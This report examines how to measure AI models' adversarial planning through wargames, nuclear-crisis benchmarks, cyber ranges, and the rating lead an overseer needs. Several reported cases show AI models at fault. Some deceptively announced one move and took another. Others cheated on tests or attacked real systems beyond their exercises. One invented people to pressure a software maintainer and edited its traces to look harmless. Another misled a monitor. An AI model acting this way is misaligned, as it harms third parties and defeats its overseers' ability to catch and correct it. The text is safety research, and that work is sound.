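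### What a measure of skill would need

A wargame can be a poor test of its players even if it is excellent for exploring decisions. The Blue team may have lost because it had the weaker fleet, or because the umpire disliked its plan. To measure skill, the designers would have to fix the winning condition before play starts. Otherwise, if Blue takes an island but loses half its navy, they could call the result either a win or a loss.

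Evaluators would have to run the game many times. If a team wins six games out of ten, that is weak evidence that it is better than its opponent, since an equal team would do at least as well 38% of the time. The teams should also swap sides, because testing a team on only one side can make it look much better or worse than it is. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language-model agent against the demonstration players on a wargaming platform called MiaoSuan. Across 16 scenarios, the agent won an average of 63% of its games against the blue player but only 19% against the red one. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red.

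Games between models can rank the models, but they don't show how a model compares with the people who may have to oversee it. That comparison requires some of the opponents to be human experts.

The hardest requirement is an adjudicator whom the players can't sway. In a free game, a team can do well by writing a plan that sounds convincing to the umpire, which tests persuasion. Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees.

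Epstein measured how much depends on the adjudicator when AI models fill that role. The exercise concerned a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and the action succeeds if a 20-sided die rolls that number or higher. A target of 7 gives the action a 70% chance. If another adjudicator sets the target at 9, the chance drops to 60%, because a roll of 7 or 8 now fails.

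Epstein kept the players' 378 actions and the die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudication. When judges could adjust a target number from the rulebook, rerunning the same judge changed 3 to 6% of outcomes. When judges set the target without that number, rerunning changed 14 to 16%, or about six outcomes in an average game. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the total number of successes changed by eight because most of the reversals cancelled out.

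Random variation of this kind matters less over many games, but a judge's preference for a certain style of plan doesn't average out. A player could learn to exploit that preference, as the critics did in Kenton and colleagues' debate training. Epstein's players followed a script, so the study doesn't show how far a clever player could sway the judge. It also measures only how much rulings vary, not which are right. A rigid rulebook would remove the problem, but also most of the freedom that makes wargames resemble real opposition.

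### Payne's nuclear crises

Research on language models in wargames began with worries about escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations. It scored how aggressive their actions were, to assess how dangerous such models would be without human oversight. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended with the deployment of nuclear weapons.

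*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to testing adversarial planning. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model had to assess the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then announce an action and privately choose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved simultaneously. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only a description of each option, but Payne assigned each one a number from −95 to 1,000 for the analysis. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

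| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Actions that matched the announcement | Average forecast error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72–75% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 72–75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 149 |

The forecast errors show that the models had some grasp of their opponents, but they are hard to compare. Claude and GPT-5.2 often had to predict Gemini, which behaved erratically, while Gemini faced itself only once. Claude's and GPT-5.2's lower errors may therefore be more impressive than they look. The average errors also depend on how Payne spaced the options, with nuclear threats and alerts starting at 125 points and the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450.

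An average also hides mistakes at decisive moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude held a large lead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down, and GPT-5.2 destroyed it soon afterward. An overseer could make the same mistake with a model that has behaved well for months but whose incentives are about to change.

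### Announcements and deception

While the stakes were low, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, Claude did more than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the study, quotes Claude's private reasoning before one of these escalations. Claude expected its rival to count on continued restraint, and wrote that its own move "exploits that miscalculation". This is adversarial planning in the full sense because the plan depends on what the opponent believes and how it came to believe it.

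However, comparing a model's announcements with its actions doesn't always show whether it was being deceptive. GPT-5.2 sometimes announced a harsh action and then took a mild one, which could have been a bluff or a change of mind. It did this on turn 18 of a game against Gemini. On turn 19 it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. The move caught Gemini completely off guard, even though GPT-5.2 had announced it truthfully.

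Payne argues that GPT-5.2 deliberately exploited its reputation for restraint. But the record would look the same if GPT-5.2 had planned nothing and abandoned restraint only because the deadline was near. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to look for a plan in its earlier reasoning, or change the deadline partway through a game and see whether its behaviour changed.

Payne's design meets some of the requirements for measuring skill. Every game had a winner, the opponents could adapt, and players chose from a menu instead of having to persuade an umpire. But each model played only 12 games against the others. Claude came first with eight wins, but an average player would do at least as well by luck 19% of the time. The ranking also reversed in games with a deadline, and because deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate their effect from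 that of the rest of the scenario. No humans played. The study is therefore good evidence that these models try to deceive and outguess an opponent when a game calls for it, but only weak evidence of how well they do it.

### Where the escalation comes from

In the 21 games of Payne's study, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. According to Payne, models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games, and when one side used them, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

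Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame escalation on the models' training data, which they say contains a lot about coercion and deterrence but relatively little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the way the games are set up. They had AI players represent two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let the players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again in a second version that gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

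League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't decide between the two explanations from these results. Unlike in Payne's game, their players had no assigned goals at first and could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Still, the third version's outcome is hard to explain by training data alone, because the nuclear strikes followed a change in Red's instructions.

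According to the website Uncrowned Armory, Edward Geist, a senior policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, said Payne's scoring seemed to reward even a marginal advantage at the moment nuclear war began. If so, escalating might have been the right way to play. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that highly abstract computer wargames encourage escalation in general because they hide the ethical consequences of a conflict.

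These doubts matter a good deal for predicting how a model would behave in a crisis. They matter less for measuring planning skill, provided the players know the winning condition and researchers don't treat aggression as a sign of ability. A model that accepts a compromise may have planned better than one that keeps fighting, and a model that escalates may simply be following its instructions well.

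### A benchmark of inclination

In December 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI released a benchmark of nuclear decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, describe 151 scenarios by experts in international relations. In a typical one, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five responses:

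- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force.

Other scenarios are about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, act against another state's nuclear programme or cooperate with an arms control agreement. The researchers varied the states involved and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

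NDM Bench measures which actions a model is inclined to recommend. Each scenario ends after the model makes one choice, so no opponent responds, and no correct answer exists to score the choice against. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, but this doesn't mean that either would be harder to beat in a real crisis. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models are best suited to advise on nuclear decisions.

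The answers are unreliable even as measures of inclination. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give the same answer in all five runs about that often. Across models, agreement ranged from 25% to 72%. A single playthrough of a wargame is a poor guide to what a model usually does, because it contains many such choices and each can change the ones that follow.

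Which state the model advised also made a large difference. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Sentences that raised the pressure towards a nuclear strike shifted the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues note that different advice for different states may be strategically appropriate, and that they can't tell from their design whether it is.

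The researchers could statistically distinguish 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the escalation scenarios, but none in the scenarios about whether to build nuclear weapons. A developer who checked only how readily a model escalates would learn little about its advice on the rest of nuclear policy, and even less about whether it could outwit an overseer.

### AdvPlan-Bench

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026), another recent benchmark, is based on a better idea for measuring planning. It scores plans against an opponent's replies, because a plan that looks good by itself may fail once an opponent can search for a reply. Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues generated 150 artificial scenarios, such as an evacuation or a naval blockade. Blue's plan stays fixed, while Red draws several possible plans and uses the best one. Red should become a stronger opponent with more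 draws.

The scoring falls short of the idea. Each plan gets a quality score, which is

0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk.

Blue's advantage is then

(Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4.

An advantage of 0.5 means the plans are equally good. Blue's advantage averaged 0.518 when Red drew one plan and 0.480 when Red drew 16. Over the same range, the quality of Red's chosen plan rose from 0.163 to 0.313. A quarter of that rise is 0.0375, which accounts for the whole drop in Blue's advantage.

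The general formula doesn't account for whether Red's plan counters Blue's. If Blue sent its ships north, a Red plan that defended the south could still win if it scored well on effectiveness, cost and safety. Blue therefore lost ground only because the best of 16 plans tends to score higher than a single plan.

AdvPlan-Bench also provides no evidence yet about today's language models. Its "LLM policy" is a fixed program that stands in for a model so that others can reproduce the results. The benchmark at present measures neither a model's skill nor its inclination to escalate, and Kapanova and colleagues say that it provides no evidence about real-world decisions. The part worth keeping is the method of giving the opponent more and more chances to find a reply. With a score that depended on how the two plans interact, this method could estimate how exploitable a planner is.

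### AI tools and Air Force planners

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with professional military planners in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, the planners had to propose ways to strike a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 320 seconds per plan for the humans and 0.8 for the tools, which matches a general's statement, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), that the tools were about 400 times faster.

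The same general, Robert Claude, warned that some of the plans would not work. Their errors were subtle, such as using a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Air University, which is part of the Air Force, reported more favourably that the software was about as accurate as the humans after two weeks of development.

The third experiment, in autumn 2025, produced a much larger gap. It involved planners from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from six developers. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the plans from the best AI systems were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans, which typically took around 19 minutes. This comparison somewhat favors the AI systems, because it sets the best of them against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners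 in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such scenarios.

The reported results don't include a contest with an enemy who was free to adapt. According to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026), the tasks included rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. The published figures cover the planners' speed and how many of their plans were viable. A route can be viable in terms of fuel, time and risk and still lead into an ambush if the enemy guesses it. The officers who graded the CADET program's battle plans faced the same difficulty.

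Speed could still be a great advantage against an adapting enemy. A side that replans in seconds can react to every change while its opponent is still working on a reply to the first. The Air Force also saw faster decisions in a later battle-management experiment (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). This is a reason to test models under realistic time limits. A person who can match a model's planning when given a week might have only a minute to decide whether to stop it. Requiring human approval before an action takes effect removes some of a model's speed advantage, but only if reviewers can take the time they need.

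### Models in place of people

*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a top Air Force official expects AI to transform military wargames in the coming years. Cohen doubts that language models will ever play like experts in matrix games, where players argue for what their actions should achieve. Human players hold grudges against the organiser, prefer some players to others, forget things, and understand that in a real war their side's survival would be at stake. Cohen thinks these quirks help wargames mirror human decisions. A model without them would make the game less realistic, however well it played.

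This is a strong objection to using models as substitutes for generals or presidents. It is weaker when the aim is to measure how well the model itself can plan, because the model then doesn't have to behave like a person. But Cohen's problem would return if a developer used a second model to play the human overseer in such a test. A real reviewer may be tired, have forgotten last week's warning or distrust the model for no good reason, so a plan could beat the simulated reviewer and fail against the real one, or the reverse.

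Cohen also argues that models can't be trusted to respect a game's rules or keep its secrets, and mentions the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A player who breaks the rules ruins a military exercise, but an overseer might learn more from such a player, since a model that wanted to evade oversight wouldn't confine itself to approved moves either. A wargame that allows only moves from a menu can't show whether a model would break the rules, so a good score in it would be poor evidence that the model would stay within its permissions.

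In an earlier experiment, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams of players in the same crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to account meaningfully for differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in an adversarial planner, though newer models may do this better. The people and the models played in separate simulations, so the experiment can't show which would have won against the other.

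## Cybersecurity exercises

In most security exercises, the attacker succeeds by obtaining a secret piece of text, known as a flag. Scores are therefore easy to collect and depend little on personal judgment, unlike in a wargame, where an umpire decides whether a move worked. But most of these exercises have no defender, which limits how well they measure adversarial planning.

Cybersecurity exercises come in four kinds. In the simplest, the attacker tries to break into a single isolated target. In a harder kind, the attacker must get through many barriers across a network to reach the target. In the third, two competitors attack each other's systems while defending their own, and in the fourth, professional defenders protect the network. The first two kinds test skill and patience, but only the last two test whether the attacker can plan against an opponent. Models have done best at the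 kinds without an opponent.

### Puzzles with nobody defending

The usual capture-the-flag contest gives every team the same puzzles. Each puzzle hides a flag behind a weakness in a program, a website or a cipher. The teams race but can't interfere with one another, and nobody defends the flags.

Models have improved at these puzzles very quickly. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in success rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, and a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles. An earlier paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), calls puzzle contests a solved game for well-engineered AI agents and argues for replacing them with contests in which teams attack and defend. Both papers come from Alias Robotics, a company that makes one of those agents.

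The best human hackers still outperformed AI in recent contests, so calling these exercises "solved" was too strong. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a November 2025 contest that gave human teams and AI-assisted teams the same 36 puzzles. Across the whole field, the AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, but none solved more than 32 puzzles, while the best human team solved all 36. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the July 2026 finals of Codegate, a South Korean contest. These contests came before the strongest models of late 2026, which might well do better. Even so, an overseer who hears that a model "beats humans"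 at hacking should check whether it was compared with typical competitors or the best ones.

The choice of puzzles matters as much. Anthropic entered Claude in several contests in 2025. Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles in a March contest and none in another three weeks later. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag* (2026) lists a few kinds of puzzle that the best agents still struggle with, such as new mathematical cryptography and flaws that depend on exact timing.

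AISI measures time horizons on its own puzzle-like tasks, as METR does on software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Between late 2024 and February 2026, the length of task that the best models could handle doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, then solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the tasks can't measure the upper limit of its ability. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

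### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that an attacker has to work through in many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model starts with access to one part of the network and gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts the steps completed, so models get credit for partial progress. On this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier.

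AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It took five months to build (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026), and AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time. Two models solved it in every completed run.

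| Range | Model | Runs in which the model finished the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two results for Zero Energy's winners are much more certain than the others. A model with a 78% success rate would win 12 out of 12 attempts only about 5% of the time. By contrast, if GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed more than a third of the time.

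Nobody was defending any of these networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching during the Zero Energy runs, that OpenAI's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

These results are remarkable, but they measure planning over many steps rather than planning against an opponent. A range without a defender doesn't penalize noise or failed attempts, so a model can try every attack and retry the ones that failed. That would be a terrible plan against an active defender. Such a range can't distinguish a model that would avoid noise when necessary from one that would try everything.

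Another exercise gives limited evidence of how detectable models' activity is. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of one of its own systems, which had the same detection software as the live version. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. This result covers only detection, and an alert matters only if someone acts on it.

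Scores can also be too high because models cheat. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AISI found models trying to cheat in its cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' runs on a commercial range, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 after finding that it had looked up published solutions.

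### Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

In an attack-and-defence contest, teams get identical computers with security weaknesses. Each team has to fix the weaknesses in its own computer while breaking into the other team's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence.

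Defence looked easier than attack when any repair counted as a success. Of the 46 teams, 54.3% repaired at least one weakness, while 28.3% got into the other side's computer. But repairing one weakness is a lower standard than keeping an attacker out, and a team can secure its computer by disabling the services it runs. When Balassone and colleagues counted only defenders who also kept every service running, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9%, and when they also required that no attacker got in, it fell to 15.2%. Neither of these two rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate, though with 46 teams that doesn't prove the two sides are equal.

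Twelve of the 23 matches in these contests were draws, most often because neither side captured anything. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing a flag. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also reports ties as the most common result, at 40 to 50%, in 20-minute matches in which a model named alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A draw between two attackers that can't break in reveals little about how either would plan against a good defender, and 15 minutes leaves hardly any time to notice what the opponent is doing and respond. Matches between stronger models might be more informative.

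*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest to isolating the effect of opposition. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks, first with no defender and then with another AI agent defending them. In the two smaller networks below, the attacker had an hour each time, and the defence covered every computer.

| Network | Without a defender | With Claude Opus 4.6 defending |
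|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | all 6 flags | no flags |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | no flags |
| Company with 13 computers in reach | 11 computers in about 4 hours | 6 computers in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 computers in about 48 hours, over five sessions | none in about 7 hours |

The zeros overstate the defenders' success. In the 30-computer network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut down the business. Only captured flags counted, so this didn't hurt their score. Balassone and colleagues' matches show how much less successful a defence can be when services have to stay up.

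The last row compares 48 hours of attack with seven. Without a defender, the attacker had taken three computers in a session of about four hours and eight in one of about eleven, so it probably wouldn't have taken all 16 in seven hours anyway. The researchers also tried alias2-mini, a much smaller model, as the defender of this network. It put much of its effort into the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker got nothing in more than four and a half hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the network's existing protections. But the network had the same protections when there was no defender, so part of the difference may be luck, and one run for each pairing of attacker and defender is too few to tell how much.

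The company network is the most interesting case for adversarial planning because it showed that the attacker could recover from an opponent's move, which an undefended range could not have shown. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a full map of the network and the administrators' passwords. Its changes shut the attacker out, but the attacker found out what had changed and regained access. The attack took about three times as long as before and reached fewer computers, but the attacker still gained control of the main system. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker again took 11 computers, in about the same time as with no defender.

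Attack and defence take different skills. In the smaller networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but did as well as Opus 4.6 as a defender. Locking down a familiar network seems to take much less ability than breaking into it. This is encouraging for overseers of a stronger model, at least when their job is to close known gaps in advance. The company network, where the defender had to judge what the attacker would do next, gives them reason not to rely on this advantage in other kinds of oversight.

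Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult because better models will improve both attack and defense. This is plausible, though they haven't tested it across generations of models. It would also make the scores harder to use as a warning, because attackers might win 30% of the time both this year and next while becoming far more dangerous to an overseer who hadn't improved. Evaluators would need to test new attackers against a fixed, older defender as well as a new one.

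### Human testers and human opponents

Several researchers have compared AI agents with penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for weaknesses in their security. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention one of the more realistic comparisons, in which a system of AI agents named ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants on a university network of 8,000 computers. This is strong evidence of skill at finding a way into a network, but much weaker evidence about planning against defenders, because penetration testers work with the owner's consent and comparing what they find doesn't require anyone to try to stop them.

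Student defence competitions have human opponents, but they usually test the defending side. In March 2025, Claude took part in a two-day regional contest in the western United States, in which college teams defend a network against a human red team for 16 hours. Anthropic reports that Claude came sixth of nine. The 2026 finals of the same competition included a defending team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, given the same network and tasks as the students. In *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (2026), qweary, a member of the red team, describes bringing an AI system to the attacking side as well.

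Live attack-and-defence exercises are probably the closest thing in security to a proper test of adversarial planning, because the opponents are skilled humans with time to adapt and the defenders have to keep services running. They are also expensive and rare, and each yields only one result per team. Reversing the roles, so that a model attacks and professionals defend, and repeating the exercise many times would better address the question of oversight.

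RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends going beyond puzzles and passive targets to environments with active defenders. AISI said in its account of time horizons that it planned to add active defences to its ranges. Until it publishes results with those defences, its scores measure what a model can do when nobody is actively defending.

### The Mythos review: technical knowledge or planning?

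When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked that claim in June against all the public evidence it could gather. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

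The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Among 21 notable organisations that used the model, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more likely to be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

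Neither ability is adversarial planning, because a flaw in a program doesn't change when someone starts to exploit it. In several of the benchmarks, the model receives a description of the flaw and only has to build the exploit, which tests technical knowledge and careful engineering. The index includes AISI's ranges, which require a long sequence of steps, but these had no defenders either. Only one benchmark concerns defence, which has models write rules for detecting attacks.

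Separating technical knowledge from planning is difficult even on a cyber range. Suppose a model gets one try at each of 32 steps and needs all of them. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes 3% of its runs. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. A model could therefore go from almost never finishing to usually finishing just by becoming more reliable at technical work, without planning any better. Real agents can also retry a failed step or look for another route, and knowing when to do that is a planning skill, so their final scores reflect both technical reliability and planning.

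Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, built a benchmark to distinguish skill at individual tasks from the ability to combine them. *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix problems they have caused. Mythos Preview nearly reached the top score on two single-task benchmarks, but Epoch AI lists it as completing only 29.2% of CyScenarioBench's runs. This gap suggests that the model was limited by its ability to combine steps, although the steps may also have been harder.

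Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 59% of the scenarios, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate test uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, so success can depend on finding a previously unknown one. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in that test and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top tier.

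Evaluators could learn more by running one scenario in three ways. They would first give the model the technical solution to each step, leaving only the sequencing, then withhold the solutions, and finally add a defender. The drop in success after each change would show how much of the model's difficulty came from technical work and how much from opposition. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison already covers the last stage, but only for a few networks.

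### When tests reached real systems

Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. A test of hacking ability also gives a capable model a reason to attack something, just when some of the protections that would normally restrain it are gone. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported tests in which models acted against real people or organisations.

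In all four of Anthropic's cases, a model was looking for a flag in a fictional exercise and got into real systems through the misconfigured internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely.

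Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept pursuing the task when it could cause harm, and they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited Mythos 5's records to make that evidence clearer, it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. These were serious failures, but the models weren't planning against their overseers. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise.

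Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records, and its newest ones, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A mistaken model can evidently mislead a weaker monitor without trying to, and a threshold based on adversarial planning wouldn't catch this kind of oversight failure.

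Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

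AISI's *Incident Report*, by contrast, covers 122 runs on two ranges for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found.

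In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer reviewed the code carefully and refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm. This behaviour is much closer to adversarial planning than solving an undefended range is, because the agent predicted what would persuade the maintainer and changed its approach when it met resistance. No exercise in this field is designed to score such behaviour. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a test.

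The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July from unusual data leaving the network. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. But it had relied on general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

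Exercises that measure a model's ability therefore need their own overseer, chosen for the model under test rather than for its predecessors. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. The checks matter because some of AISI's instructions had misled agents into treating out-of-bounds actions as necessary to finish. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem. When defenders blocked their attacking agents, some of the agents attacked the computers running the exercise, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions. Adding a defender makes a range a better test of adversarial planning, but it may also make the model more likely to look for a way around the test.

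## From test scores to a threshold

A developer that has a good test of adversarial planning, with opponents who respond, and knows its model's score still has to decide which score is too high. The limit usually has to be much lower than the overseer's own score, because two equally rated players each win half their games, and an overseer that fails half the time is no use for anything important. However, an overseer with enough other advantages can succeed even if the model is the better planner.

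### The lead an overseer needs

Rearranging the Elo formula gives the rating lead that an overseer needs to keep its failure rate at *f*:

400 × log₁₀((1 − *f*)/*f*).

| Failure rate per attempt | Lead the overseer needs | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | almost certain |
| 10% | about 380 points | almost certain |
| 1% | about 800 points | 63% |
| 0.1% | about 1,200 points | 10% |
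| 0.01% | about 1,600 points | 1% |

Once failures are down to 10%, each further tenfold cut requires about 400 more points. How low the failure rate should be depends on the harm a failure would do. An auditor might accept missing one padded expense claim in ten, but no company would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing its only backup.

The last column assumes that the model makes 100 independent attempts. A developer can prevent this by shutting the model down the first time the overseer catches it. At a 1% failure rate, this reduces the chance that the model ever gets anything past the overseer from 63% to 1%. A developer that instead treats each catch as a bug, adjusts the instructions and restarts the model gives it the other 99 attempts.

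An 800-point lead is very large. The 14 models that Engels and colleagues rated spanned only 274 points of general ability. In a game where two points of general ability add one point of skill, an 800-point lead in skill would require a 1,600-point lead in general ability. Developers choose a trusted monitor because it is weak, so its own ability won't give it such a lead.

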